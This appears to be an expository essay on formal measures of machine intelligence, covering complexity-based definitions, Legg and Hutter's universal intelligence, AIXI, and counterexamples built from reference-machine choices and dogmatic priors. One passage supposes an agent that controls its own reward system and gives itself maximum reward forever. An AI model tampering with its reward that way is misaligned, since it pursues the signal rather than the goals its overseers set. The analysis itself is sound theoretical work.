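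A defender might object that adding a million random bits after the last instruction that ever runs makes a program's text more complex without changing what the program does, so it would be fairer to measure the complexity of its behavior. Legg does this by measuring a predictor's complexity as the length of the shortest program that makes the same predictions.

The counterexample still works after this change. Consider a predictor that stores a million coin tosses. It ignores its input, predicts the stored tosses in order, and then predicts 0 forever. No much shorter program can make the same predictions, because the tosses can be read off them. Yet despite its complex behaviour, the predictor learns exactly the same sequences as a program that always predicts 0, namely those that are all zeros from some point on.

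Simple predictors can also do well. Even the program that always predicts 0 learns some sequences far more complex than itself, such as a billion coin tosses followed by zeros. Legg describes a single short program that learns every sequence for which some program, from some point on, reaches the nth symbol in fewer than 2ⁿ steps. After seeing n symbols, Legg's program runs every program of at most n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps each and uses the first one that matches those symbols to predict the next. The sequences that only a complex predictor can learn are therefore so slow to compute that nobody will meet one in practice.

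This removes much of the reason for the definition. The short program is unusable in practice, since after only 100 symbols it might need around 10⁶⁰ steps to choose the next one. That suggests real predictors are complex for a different reason. A program that already contains English grammar and a list of capital cities doesn't need to search for them, so its complexity probably makes it faster more than it extends what it could eventually learn. But the program has to store the right information, and a complexity score doesn't distinguish grammar from noise.

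It may be impossible to prove that a very powerful predictor works. Legg proves that any consistent system of axioms rich enough to state the question has a limit on n, above which no one can prove that a particular predictor learns every sequence of complexity up to n bits. For reasonable choices of axioms and machine, he puts this limit at around 1,000. If such proofs existed for larger n, a short program could search for one and print the predictor. The predictor would then have a short description, which his theorem rules out for predictors this powerful. Legg concludes that work on very general prediction must at some point become mainly experimental. Experimenters judge a program by how well it predicts rather than by its complexity.

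### A bucket of random bits

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, made the same objection in his 2008 essay *Complexity and Intelligence*. He was disputing an argument that a machine cut off from the world could never make itself smarter.

The argument concerns the halting problem, which is to tell whether a given program will ever stop. No program can solve it for all programs, and one that solves it for every program up to a certain size must have a complexity of about that size. A sealed computer with no source of randomness can't increase its own Kolmogorov complexity, because its starting program already determines everything it will do. So, the argument goes, it can't extend the range of problems it can solve unless information comes in from outside.

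Yudkowsky calls this a non sequitur because, as with Legg's theorem, the fact that a skill requires a minimum complexity doesn't mean that extra complexity adds skill. "Swallowing a bucket of random bits will increase your Kolmogorov complexity too," he writes. Storing a billion coin tosses on a robot's hard drive adds about a billion bits to its complexity but doesn't make it better at mathematics.

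He also gives an example in the other direction, a 400-bit program that simulates a whole universe on a computer with unlimited memory. Life evolves in that universe and eventually builds a civilisation that spans galaxies. Since the program reproduces all of it, the entire civilisation has a complexity of about 400 bits, the same as 50 characters of random text. The person who typed in the program has a much higher complexity, so the definition ranks the typist above everything the civilisation ever learned.

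Applying the definition to single minds instead of whole universes would make its problem worse. Picking out one mind in the simulation takes many bits, because one has to specify where it is. Yudkowsky points out that Earth is more complex than the universe that contains it for the same reason. A member of the civilisation would then rank above the civilisation itself, mostly because of the bits needed to specify that member's location.

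### Repairs that discount noise

In his notebook entry *Algorithmic Information Theory* (2015), the statistician Cosma Shalizi doubts that Kolmogorov complexity is a useful measure of complexity, because it is highest for completely random things. Other researchers have tried to define complexity in a way that excludes noise, and someone who wants to define intelligence by inner complexity might use one of their measures.

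Two strings, each a million bits long, are enough to test them. One is a record of coin tosses. The other is the output of a program in an example of Yudkowsky's, which simulates evolution through 10⁴⁴ organisms, makes them compete, and prints a description of the winner. If this program is 10,000 bits long and there is no quicker way to find the winner, the second string is simple in Kolmogorov's sense, because a short program produces it, but that program has to run for an extremely long time.

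The physicist Charles Bennett proposed logical depth in the 1980s. In a common version, the depth of a string x is the running time of the fastest program that prints it, counting only programs that are nearly as short as possible:

depth(x) = min { time(p) : U(p) = x and l(p) ≤ K(x) + s },

where s is a small allowance, perhaps 100 bits. For the coin tosses, a program that simply contains the string and prints it is short enough to count, and it finishes almost at once, so the string is shallow. The same method isn't allowed for the winning organism, because a program that contains the whole description is about 990,000 bits too long. Any program short enough to count has to work the answer out, so this string is very deep.

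Moshe Koppel's measure, sophistication, splits a description of x into a program p, which is meant to hold the pattern, and data d, which holds the accidental details. The program must stop whatever data it receives, since otherwise it could be a general-purpose interpreter and all the pattern could hide in the data. Sophistication is the length of the shortest suitable program:

soph(x) = min { l(p) : U(p, d) = x for some d, and l(p) + l(d) ≤ K(x) + s }.

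For the coin tosses, the program can be "copy the data", which takes a few bits. For the winning organism, the program and data together take about 10,000 bits, so the organism's sophistication can't be much higher than that, however long the tournament lasted.

Murray Gell-Mann and Seth Lloyd's effective complexity is a closely related measure. It is the length of the shortest description of a string's regularities, which they represent as a collection of strings of which the given string is a typical member. Describing the collection and then picking out the string must also take little more than K(x) bits in total. The coin tosses are typical of all strings of a million bits, and that collection has a very short description. The winning organism can be the sole member of its own collection, and describing that collection again takes at most about 10,000 bits. The result also depends on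 which regularities someone thinks are worth describing.

| Measure | A million coin tosses | The winning organism |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Kolmogorov complexity | about 1,000,000 bits | about 10,000 bits |
| Logical depth | very low | enormous |
| Sophistication | a few bits | at most about 10,000 bits |
| Effective complexity | a few bits | at most about 10,000 bits |

All of these repairs deal with the random string. Only logical depth also gives the organism a high score, and that score depends on the work that went into producing the description, regardless of what the organism can do. A hard drive that holds the results of a month-long calculation is deep if the calculation has no shortcut, but it does nothing, much like the library that Henmon's definition seemed to count as intelligent.

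Legg's predictor causes a worse problem. Its stored number h is nearly incompressible, so with a modest allowance s, the program that prints h is short enough to count. That makes h shallow, and its sophistication and effective complexity are close to zero, as they are for coin tosses. None of the repaired measures can distinguish the predictor that learns every sequence up to n bits from the copy with a random number in it. They measure structure better than Kolmogorov complexity does, but they still measure what a system is made of, and these two programs differ in how well they predict.

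### Choi's intelligence density

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, counts what a system can produce and treats the length of its description as a cost. The intelligence density of a system S is

I(S) = log₂ N(S) / C(S),

where C(S) is the length in bits of the program and data that specify the system, and N(S) is the number of independent outputs it can give to different inputs. Two outputs are independent if having one of them hardly shortens the description of the other.

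A program of a million random bits that always produces the same output scores zero, because N is 1 and its logarithm is 0. Choi estimates that a brain's synapses hold about 10¹⁴ bits, or 12.5 terabytes. A large hard drive full of random bits would therefore score higher than a brain on the original definition, but on Choi's definition those bits count against the drive.

Choi cares more about how the density changes as problems get bigger than about the density itself. A system "knows" a domain, such as multiplication, if its description stays the same size while the number of independent outputs grows without limit. Choi estimates that long multiplication takes about 800 bits to describe, including the single-digit multiplication table. Two numbers of n digits each can form about 10²ⁿ pairs, so the density is about 6.6n/800, which grows with n. A circuit that adds n-bit numbers doesn't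 know addition in this sense, because longer numbers need more gates, and a lookup table grows even faster.

An echo program, which reads its input and prints it back, knows its domain by Choi's definition. Suppose the program is 100 bits long. It gives a different output for each of the 2ⁿ possible n-bit inputs. Nearly all of these outputs are incompressible, and having one doesn't help describe another. So log₂ N is about n, and the density is about n/100, which grows without limit as n increases. For two 1,000-digit numbers, or about 6,600 bits of input, the echo program has a density of about 66, compared with about 8 for the multiplication method.

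Choi's proof that long multiplication qualifies also covers the echo program. The proof assumes a short rule that the system applies repeatedly, and Choi argues that the outputs are independent because they inherit the unpredictability of the inputs. Copying one symbol at a time is such a rule, and an exact copy inherits all of the input's unpredictability. In defining knowing, Choi adds that only a system whose mechanism "captures the generative structure" of the domain can achieve such growth, but presents this as a consequence of the growth and not as a further condition. The echo program achieves the growth without any grasp of arithmetic.

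If outputs had to be correct, the echo program would not qualify at multiplication, since it would answer "12 × 34" with "12 × 34". In the abstract, Choi describes a knowing system as one that can produce correct outputs, but later says that the definition of intelligence density makes no reference to correctness. Choi calls a system whose density grows without limit but whose answers are wrong "a powerful but poorly calibrated generalizer, not an unintelligent one". Choi also concedes that a source of true randomness technically passes, and says that correctness determines whether such a capacity is directed at a domain.

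Choi's second measure, contextuality, is meant to combine correctness and independence. It is high when the context nearly determines the output. If the context includes the input, the echo program also scores extremely high on this measure, because its output is a copy of the input.

The simplest repair is to count only correct outputs. The echo program then scores almost nothing at multiplication, but it still has a perfect record at copying. A defender could accept that it knows copying, which seems harmless, since we might say the same of a photocopier. But its density at copying is still higher than the multiplication method's density at multiplying, and the formula gives multiplication no extra weight. Choi accepts a similar result for addition and multiplication, and says that multiplication is more complex but not more intelligent. We can use the repaired measure to judge whether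 a program has mastered a given task, and how compactly. To compare the intelligence of programs that do different things, we also have to decide which tasks count and how much.

The long random program therefore refutes definitions that rate an agent by its own complexity, and attempts to repair those definitions by discounting noise fail for a related reason. It does not refute definitions that rate an agent by its performance. For example, adding a million random bits to a Hutter Prize entry would make the entry larger without compressing anything. Universal intelligence, Legg and Hutter's measure of the reward an agent earns across all computable environments, also uses Kolmogorov complexity, but applies it to the environments rather than the agent, so a random program scores only what its actions happen to earn.

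## Legg and Hutter's measure: reward earned across all computable environments

Universal intelligence formalizes an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and expresses that ability as a number. In *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents*, Legg and Hutter (2005) point out that experts stress learning and adaptation when they define intelligence, which implies that the agent doesn't fully know its environment in advance. To get a formula, they also had to decide what counts as achieving a goal, which environments to include, and how to combine results from infinitely many of them. Most objections to the measure are objections to one of these decisions.

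### Goals as rewards

An examiner can tell a person what to aim for but can't explain a goal to a dog or a fly, so Legg and Hutter use rewards, as animal trainers do. In every round, the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The agent's only fixed goal is to collect as much reward as it can. If an environment rewards winning at chess, then winning at chess becomes the agent's goal, though the agent has to find this out for itself.

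"As much as it can" is ambiguous when rewards arrive over time. Suppose one agent immediately finds a way to earn 0.9 a round, while another explores for 80 rounds at an average of 0.2 and then earns 1 a round. The first agent is ahead after 100 rounds, with 90 to the second's 36, but the second is ahead after 1,000 rounds, with 936 to the first's 900.

The usual solution is to discount later rewards, multiplying the reward in round i by γ^i for some number γ below 1. With γ = 0.95, a reward of 0.7 ten rounds away is worth about 0.42 now, and the agent has little reason to look more than about 20 rounds ahead. Whatever the value of γ, some task will need more foresight than that. Legg and Hutter didn't want a definition with an adjustable number in it, so they admit only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. The value of agent π in environment μ is then the reward it can expect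 to collect over all time:

V(π, μ) = E[r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …] ≤ 1.

Each environment now has its own reward schedule. If an environment offers a reward of 2^(−k) in round k, half the total is available in the first round and little is left for agents that learn slowly. Those agents have more time to learn in an environment that offers 0.001 a round for a thousand rounds.

Legg and Hutter's measure requires the environment to respect a limit on rewards, which may seem unrealistic. They reply that a reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, like the pain of touching something hot, and not something the universe itself contains. A more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and keeps rewards within the limit. They don't want the agent to control this system, because a perfect agent would then give itself the maximum reward forever, which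 they compare to a person taking drugs.

### Which environments count, and how much

The measure covers every environment whose probabilities a computer could calculate. These environments can still behave randomly. For example, a very short program can state the probabilities of a series of fair coin tosses, though no program can predict the results. If the physical universe is not computable, the measure leaves out the environment we live in. Legg and Hutter answer that no known law of physics is uncomputable in this sense, and that computable approximations would still be accurate enough for a good agent to rely on.

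There are infinitely many computable environments, so they can't all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter give environment μ the weight 2^(−K(μ)), where K(μ) is in essence the length of the shortest program that describes it. Each extra bit halves the weight. The universal intelligence of agent π, written with a capital upsilon, is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ),

where the sum runs over all computable environments that respect the limit on rewards.

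No program that the reference machine accepts is the beginning of another. A series of coin tosses can therefore begin with at most one of these programs, and the chance that it begins with a particular program of length l is 2^(−l). The weights thus add up to at most 1, so every agent's score lies between 0 and 1.

Legg and Hutter favour simple environments because of Occam's razor, the principle that one should prefer the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Intelligence tests already depend on this principle. Anyone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 is supposed to continue with 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then gives 58. Legg and Hutter want the measure to reward agents, on average, for using Occam's razor, even if it sometimes leads them to the wrong answer.

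They illustrate this with a game. A stranger lays out twenty $10 notes and asks about each one, "Yes or no?" A player who says yes gets the note, except that the stranger shoots anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. Someone not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no to that note and survive, but yes is still the intelligent answer given what the player knows. Saying yes also scores higher under the formula. If the trap takes ten extra bits to describe, the ordinary game has about a thousand times as much weight as the version with the trap, so refusing only the thirteenth note loses more in the ordinary game than it gains in the other.

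Legg and Hutter distinguish a problem's difficulty from the complexity of its environment, which matters if one expects a measure of intelligence to give more weight to hard problems. They call a problem difficult if its simplest good solution is complex. In their example, a very complex environment, with intricate relationships between actions and observations, gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. An agent would have great trouble predicting what it will see next, but it doesn't need to. Every policy is perfect, including doing nothing, so the problem is as easy as possible.

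Legg and Hutter weight environments by their complexity because Occam's razor concerns how likely an environment is, which doesn't depend on how easy it is to earn rewards there. With the formula otherwise unchanged, weighting environments by the simplicity of their best solution would also make the sum infinite, because doing nothing is a perfect solution in infinitely many environments, which would all get the same weight. In his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Legg still thinks that weighting by the simplest good solution may have some merit, since a similar approach can work well when combining the advice of many predictors.

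Giving the most weight to the hardest problems isn't possible either. Only finitely many environments have a complexity below any given limit, so for the weights to have a finite total, they must shrink towards zero as complexity grows. Legg made much the same point in a June 2007 comment on a blog post about the measure, arguing that complex things have to be less probable because there are so many more of them. This argument doesn't show that the weight has to halve with every bit, and a slower decline would give complex environments more influence.

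### A toy universe

Suppose there were only three environments, each lasting 1,000 rounds. In each round the agent chooses "up" or "down" and receives a reward of up to 0.001.

- A has a one-bit program and pays every time, whatever the agent does.
- B has a two-bit program and pays for "up".
- C has a three-bit program and pays for alternating, that is, whenever the action differs from the previous one. (The action before the first round counts as "up".)

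Environments A, B and C have weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. An agent that always chooses "up" earns all the reward in A and B and none in C, so it scores 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.125 × 0 = 0.75. A random agent earns half the reward in B and C. A learner that wastes about a tenth of the rounds in B and C while it works out what earns reward gets 0.9 in each.

| Agent | Reward in A | Reward in B | Reward in C | Score |
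| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.6875 |
| Always "up" | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| Learner | 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8375 |

Environment A, the easy one, gives every agent 0.5, even one that takes no action. That is well over half of each score in the table. It doesn't change the agents' ranking, but it makes them look more alike than they are. The learner's score is only 22% higher than the random agent's, but it would be 80% higher without A.

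The agent that always chooses "up" beats the random agent without learning anything, because "up" earns reward in the simpler of the two environments where actions affect reward. If C had the two-bit program and B the three-bit one, that agent would score 0.625, below the random agent. Which program is shorter depends on the reference machine.

The blogger joked that stones would be very intelligent if the reward were age. Legg replied that nobody chooses the reward, because the measure already includes every computable way of giving it. An environment that rewards age gives all agents a high reward, and some environments give none to any agent. The measure separates smart agents from dumb ones through environments where reward depends on what the agent does, sometimes in very subtle ways. Legg is right about how the agents would rank, though a stone would still receive whatever reward the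 easy environments give.

### Ranking some simple agents

Legg and Hutter check the formula against agents whose ranking seems obvious. They rank an agent that acts at random last, or at least below every agent that isn't trying to fail, because it can't exploit even the simplest regularity.

Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat Garry Kasparov at chess in 1997, also gets a very low score. It does extremely well at chess, but chess is only one environment and has little weight. If the shortest program for chess were 1,000 bits long, perfect play would add only about 10^(−301) to the score. Deep Blue is useless in other environments, whereas Kasparov would still be formidable if the rules of chess changed.

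Legg admits that the measure gives counterintuitive results when it compares specialists. An agent that can only learn to predict endless zeros or endless ones fails in almost every environment, but it outranks Deep Blue because those two sequences have such short programs. Legg replies that any human who can play chess can also spot a row of zeros. He concludes that such extreme cases arise only with artificial constructions, but the definition is meant for machines, which are all artificial.

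The emphasis on simple problems goes well beyond chess. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019), which proposes a different way of comparing agents, points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100 bits, but an agent's score depends almost entirely on the others. The measure therefore gives almost no weight to whether an agent can run a factory. Deep Blue shows that a machine can be good at something complicated without being good at simple things. This weakens the defense that an agent has to master simple things first, which is usually true of people.

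The next agent in the ranking learns in a very basic way, by keeping a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten it takes the action with the best record for the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. Legg and Hutter place it above the random agent and Deep Blue because many environments have at least some structure that it can use.

This agent can't learn to alternate, because it ignores its own previous action. A second learner keeps statistics on the last two actions, observations and rewards, so it can do well in an environment that rewards the agent only for changing its action.

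But the second learner still looks only one round ahead. Legg and Hutter imagine a playground slide on which the agent can rest at the bottom or climb. Resting in round k gives a reward of 2^(−k−4), climbing gives none, and sliding down in round k, after climbing in the round before, gives 2^(−k). An agent that maximizes only the next reward stays at the bottom and earns 1/16 in total. One that alternates between climbing and sliding from the first round earns 1/4 + 1/16 + 1/64 + …, for a total of 1/3. Their third learner adds up the estimated rewards for the next two rounds and so learns to climb.

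Legg and Hutter conclude that each learner generally scores higher than the one before, because it can adapt to every regularity its predecessor could, and to others. This argument is plausible but not a proof, because a longer memory needs a bigger table, which takes longer to fill. In an environment that simply rewards "up", the agent with the shorter memory will probably learn sooner, and if rewards shrink quickly, the other agent loses a lot by learning later. The more flexible agent scores higher overall only if it gains more in environments such as the alternating one than it loses in simpler ones. Legg and Hutter say that more complex agents are usually hard to rank.

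Legg and Hutter don't know where people belong in this ranking. Much of the human brain is specialised for information from human sense organs, so they suggest that some learning algorithms might not be far behind us.

### AIXI

Hutter's ideal agent, AIXI, is at the top. It consists of a universal prior and a planner.

In the simplest case, the agent knows its environment. It considers every possible action, every response the environment might give, every action it could take next, and so on. It weights each possible future by its probability and chooses the action with the highest expected reward, assuming that its later choices will also maximize expected reward.

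An agent in an unknown environment doesn't have these probabilities. The universal prior supplies them much as in Solomonoff induction, by giving each environment an initial probability in proportion to 2^(−K(μ)) and updating it as the history grows. If ξ is the resulting mixture of all computable environments and x stands for an observation together with its reward, AIXI's action in round t is the one that maximises

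Σ max Σ … max Σ (rₜ + rₜ₊₁ + … + rₘ) ξ(xₜ … xₘ | history, aₜ … aₘ),

where each Σ runs over the possible values of the next x, each "max" picks the best next action, and the last round m goes to infinity.

In the toy universe, AIXI begins with probabilities of 4/7 for A, 2/7 for B and 1/7 for C. It chooses "up" first. If this earns a reward, the environment must be A or B, and "up" is best in both, so AIXI keeps choosing it. If the first "up" earns nothing, the environment must be C, and AIXI alternates from then on. It loses one round's reward in C and none in A or B, which gives it a score of 0.874875 out of a conceivable 0.875. If it had started with "down", it would have lost one round's reward in B, which is twice as likely as C.

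An agent's universal intelligence is its expected reward in the mixture ξ, which AIXI maximises by definition, so AIXI gets the highest score. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* defined an order of intelligence among agents to give a precise meaning to the claim that AIXI was the most intelligent, and Legg and Hutter later derived their measure from this order. AIXI's top score is therefore no evidence that the measure captures intelligence. That evidence has to come from the informal definition and from the ranking of simpler agents.

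AIXI can also make terrible mistakes. Legg describes an environment with two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful reward forever and the other to none. Like any agent that hasn't been told which door is which, AIXI can only guess. Hutter proved that if one agent can learn to behave optimally in every environment in some class, then a version of AIXI whose prior covers only that class will learn to do so too. The theorem doesn't apply to the full AIXI, because its prior covers both this environment and the one with the doors switched, and no agent can do well in both.

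No computer can run AIXI, and Hutter describes it in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012) as more a theory or formal definition than an algorithm. But it remains a reference point. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-written by Legg and Hutter, treats "Universal AI" as the endpoint of a continuum of machine intelligence.

### Replies to critics

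The measure depends only on behaviour. Long before it was proposed, the philosopher Ned Block challenged such definitions by imagining a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. Legg and Hutter accept that the same challenge applies to their measure. They answer that an agent with a very high score can solve a huge range of problems, and that they "simply do not care" whether it does so with a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table.

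An agent that follows a finite table can score within 0.02 of AIXI. Some finite set of environments carries all but 0.01 of the total weight. In each of these, AIXI's total reward is limited, so after some round its expected remaining reward is less than 0.01. The table lists what AIXI would do for every possible history up to the latest of those rounds, and the agent does nothing after that. It loses at most 0.01 by stopping early and at most 0.01 across all the other environments combined.

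Block's counterexample therefore applies to universal intelligence, and Legg and Hutter accept the result rather than repair the definition. This is reasonable if the aim is to solve problems, since the lookup table would solve them. The definition is less satisfactory as an account of what we ordinarily mean by intelligence, because we would credit the intelligence to whoever worked out the table's entries.

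Legg and Hutter answer John Searle's Chinese room argument in the same way. If understanding makes no difference to what a system can do, it doesn't matter for their purposes. If it does, their measure already accounts for it, because it covers performance in every well-defined situation. They say the same of consciousness, creativity and emotion.

A definition based on behaviour can also miss intelligence that an agent doesn't show. Legg considers someone sitting quietly in a dark room thinking about a problem, Stephen Hawking disconnected from his wheelchair and talking computer, and a child who rushes through an IQ test to go out and play. He replies that calling an agent intelligent means that it would behave intelligently in some reasonable test, which may have to be oral for a blind person or include an incentive for the child.

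This seems right about people, but it goes beyond the formula. Υ scores an agent through one fixed set of inputs and outputs, whereas Legg's reply lets the examiner look for a better set. The examiner could, for example, add a planner to the program that predicts beginners' chess moves, and whether that program counts as intelligent would then depend on how much help is "reasonable".

Legg answers the complaint that the measure disagrees with everyday intuitions by comparing "intelligence" to "energy". People say they are full of energy on a spring morning, and physicists don't change their definition to suit them. But physicists have laws about energy that justify keeping their definition. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* expresses doubt that anyone will prove interesting structural properties of Legg and Hutter's measure, because any such result would either depend on particular choices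 in the definition or be too general to be informative. If so, the measure lacks the kind of support that the physicists' definition has.

Other critics cite the "no free lunch" theorem to argue that no agent can be good at everything. Roughly, the theorem is that all methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem with equal weight. If every continuation of the past were equally likely, an agent could learn nothing from experience. Legg and Hutter reply that the theorem doesn't apply because their weights are far from equal. They are right, but this means an agent can be generally intelligent only relative to a choice of weights.

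The blog's author questioned that choice, writing that a cat is unlikely to live in the empty space between galaxies, although that is a very simple environment. Legg replied that nearly everything in the universe is empty space, and that someone who objects to this may not want a *universal* measure. For a measure of intelligence on Earth, he suggested calculating complexity relative to a body of knowledge about the world, such as Wikipedia. He also conceded that the choice of reference machine matters more here than it does for Solomonoff induction.

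## How a do-nothing agent can score near the maximum

In the toy universe of three environments, the agent that always chose "up" scored 0.75 and the learner scored 0.8375. Suppose we switch to a reference machine on which the program for environment C, which rewards alternating, takes ten bits instead of three. C's weight falls from 0.125 to about 0.001. The agent that always chooses "up" still scores 0.75 because it never got any reward in C, but the learner's score falls to about 0.726.

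The agent that learns nothing now ranks above the one that learns, although both behave as before and every environment gives the same rewards. The only change is to the reference machine, and it amounts to seven bits, less than one typed character. If the two actions are positions of a switch that stays at "up" unless somebody pulls it down, the higher-ranked agent is one that does nothing.

### A machine built around one environment

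Hibbard (2008), in *Distribution of Environments in Formal Measures of Intelligence*, showed how to modify a universal machine so that it stays universal but gives nearly all the weight to any chosen environment. The new machine runs that environment when the program is the single digit 1, and runs any program of the old machine when eleven zeros are put in front of it. The chosen environment then has a weight of one half, and all the others together have less than a thousandth. Every agent's score is therefore half its reward in the chosen environment, plus almost nothing.

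Suppose the chosen environment gives a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on for as long as the agent does nothing, and gives no further reward once it acts. The do-nothing agent scores at least 0.5, and no agent can score above 0.5005. An agent that acts in the first round scores less than 0.0005, even if it performs perfectly in every other environment.

A poor agent can also beat a better one on an ordinary machine. Hibbard points out that lucky actions in the first rounds of a few simple environments can give an agent a lead that a better agent never makes up in difficult ones, because simple environments carry so much weight. In the original toy universe, suppose that B gave half its total reward in the first round. A learner that happened to try "down" first would lose 0.125, which is as much as it could ever get from all environments with programs longer than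 three bits, however many we added.

### A trap that AIXI never tests

Hibbard's machine favours the do-nothing agent by rewarding it for doing nothing. Leike and Hutter don't need this special reward. They start with any computable policy, such as "do nothing", and the ordinary mixture of all computable environments, then define another environment that works as a trap. While the agent follows the policy, the trap produces exactly the observations and rewards that the ordinary mixture would. If the agent ever departs from the policy, it gets no reward from then on, which Leike and Hutter call going to hell.

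The trap gets a weight of 1/2, and the weight of the ordinary mixture shrinks to ε/2, where ε is a small number. If ε is 0.01, AIXI starts out with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of the trap. Nothing it sees while it obeys can change those odds, because the trap gives each observation the same probability as the ordinary mixture does. If AIXI disobeys, it earns nothing in the trap and at most 1 outside it, so its expected reward is at most 1/101, or about 0.0099. AIXI therefore does nothing as long as it expects doing nothing to earn more than 0.01.

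Leike and Hutter call these weights a dogmatic prior because the fear of hell makes AIXI conform to any arbitrary ideology. AIXI departs from the do-nothing policy only when it expects almost no further reward from following it. After any history, there are still some possible environments in which rewards will arrive whatever the agent does, so the expected reward from doing nothing never falls to zero. A small enough ε therefore keeps AIXI doing nothing for any chosen number of rounds. Leike and Hutter discount later rewards, so what AIXI does after that hardly affects its score.

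AIXI, the agent that was supposed to be the most intelligent, scores close to the lowest possible value if we give it a dogmatic prior built around a terrible policy and keep the ordinary weights in the measure. In one of Leike and Hutter's examples, AIXI earns a reward for each bit of a sequence that it predicts correctly, and the policy gets only every third bit right. AIXI sticks to the policy and does worse than an agent that guesses at random.

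One can also keep AIXI unchanged and choose a measure on which it scores badly. Leike and Hutter give nearly all the weight, 1 − ε, to a single environment. An agent whose first action there is the one AIXI would take never receives any reward, while an agent that takes any other first action receives the maximum reward forever. AIXI therefore scores at most ε, and every agent that starts differently scores at least 1 − ε.

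The do-nothing agent scores near the maximum when the dogmatic prior is used for both AIXI and the measure. AIXI always gets the highest score on a measure that has the same weights as its own prior. With these weights, AIXI does almost exactly what the do-nothing agent does, so the do-nothing agent must score almost as high. The same argument works for any other computable policy. The trap takes away the reward that more active agents would have earned, while the do-nothing agent earns no more in ordinary environments than it did before.

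### Why no agent can be ruled out

Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, a property that seems not to depend on the weights. An agent is Pareto optimal if no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. The textbook *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) notes that other agents can still beat AIXI on Earth if they start with knowledge about Earth. For example, Google's driving software would be a safer driver than AIXI, although it would do worse than AIXI in environments that have nothing to do with driving.

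Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in all of them and better in some. For example, AIXI does worse than the do-nothing agent in at least one environment. At some point in some history, AIXI acts and the do-nothing agent doesn't. A computable environment can reproduce that history up to that point, then give maximum reward forever if the agent does nothing in the next round and no reward if it acts. The same construction works for any two policies that behave differently, so Pareto optimality doesn't distinguish AIXI from an agent that does nothing.

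### Why Kolmogorov complexity survives a change of machine

Switching from the ordinary machine to Hibbard's adds at most eleven bits to the complexity of any string, which is negligible for a string with a complexity of a million bits. But universal intelligence weights each environment by 2 raised to the negative of its complexity, so eleven extra bits divide an environment's weight by 2,048. An agent that earned most of its score in that environment loses nearly all of that part of its score.

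The constant becomes negligible only as strings get longer. Sterkenburg points out that for any one string, the complexities assigned by two machines can differ by as much as we like. An agent's score has the same problem. It is a single number between 0 and 1 that doesn't grow, so the choice of machine can still matter.

Solomonoff induction also uses these weights, but it recovers from bad ones because it sees the next symbol whatever it predicted. If it starts with odds of 100 to 1 in favor of a false hypothesis, that hypothesis loses weight each time it predicts badly. AIXI sees only the results of the actions it takes. Leike and Hutter note that AIXI learns to predict how much reward its own policy will bring, but needn't learn what other actions would have brought. The false belief in the dogmatic prior therefore goes uncorrected, because it concerns only actions that AIXI never tries.

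One remedy is to make the agent explore more. Tor Lattimore designed an agent called BayesExp, whose average reward eventually approaches the best it could still obtain, whatever the reference machine. Leike and Hutter are not sure that this is a good standard. BayesExp has to try actions that, by its own estimates, are very likely to be extremely harmful, and an agent can meet the standard by entering a state where no action earns any reward, since no agent could do better there. More exploration improves the agent without changing the measure, so a measure with nearly all its weight on one environment would still rank the do-nothing agent near the top.

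### No free lunch

If unequal weights are the problem, one could weight every environment equally, but only if the set of environments is finite, and the "no free lunch" theorem then applies.

If a game lasts one round and "up" and "down" each give a reward of either 0 or 1, there are four possible games. Each action gives 1 in two of them, so both average 0.5. Adding a second round doesn't give a learner an advantage, because each first-round result is followed equally often by every possible set of second-round rewards.

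Hibbard proves this for environments that have finitely many states and never repeat one. If all such environments with the same number of states have equal weight, every agent scores exactly the average of the possible rewards. The proof pairs environments that are identical except for the reward they give at one moment. The agent reaches that moment the same way in both, so a lower reward in one offsets a higher reward in the other. Hibbard adds that the physical universe also never repeats a state, because of the second law of thermodynamics.

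Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, object that giving all problems equal weight would make a green sky tomorrow as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies. They show that if simpler problems have more weight, some algorithm can sort items into two classes with fewer errors than random guessing. They call this proposition "extremely weak" because it doesn't specify how much better the algorithm does.

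They also call this bias universal, meaning that it favours structured problems but no particular class of them. This claim is hard to accept without restricting the reference machine. An environment that rewards an agent for doing nothing is about as structured as an environment can be, and Hibbard's machine gives it a thousand times as much weight as all other environments combined. Any useful measure has to favour some environments, and the reference machine determines which ones.

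### Ruling out strange machines

The obvious reply is that nobody would choose a machine like Hibbard's, and Leike and Hutter agree that the machines in their proofs are unnatural. But to repair the definition this way, we need to say what makes a machine natural without first checking which agents it favours.

Müller, in *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, tried to identify the natural machines by measuring how hard machines are to imitate. Suppose a machine prints a fixed string of a million coin tosses when its program is 0, and behaves like an ordinary machine after reading a 1. It needs one extra bit to imitate the ordinary machine, while the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it, because it must be given the whole string. Müller imagined a random walk in which machines keep imitating one another according to random input. If the walk settled into a stable pattern,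 the machines it visited most often would be the natural ones.

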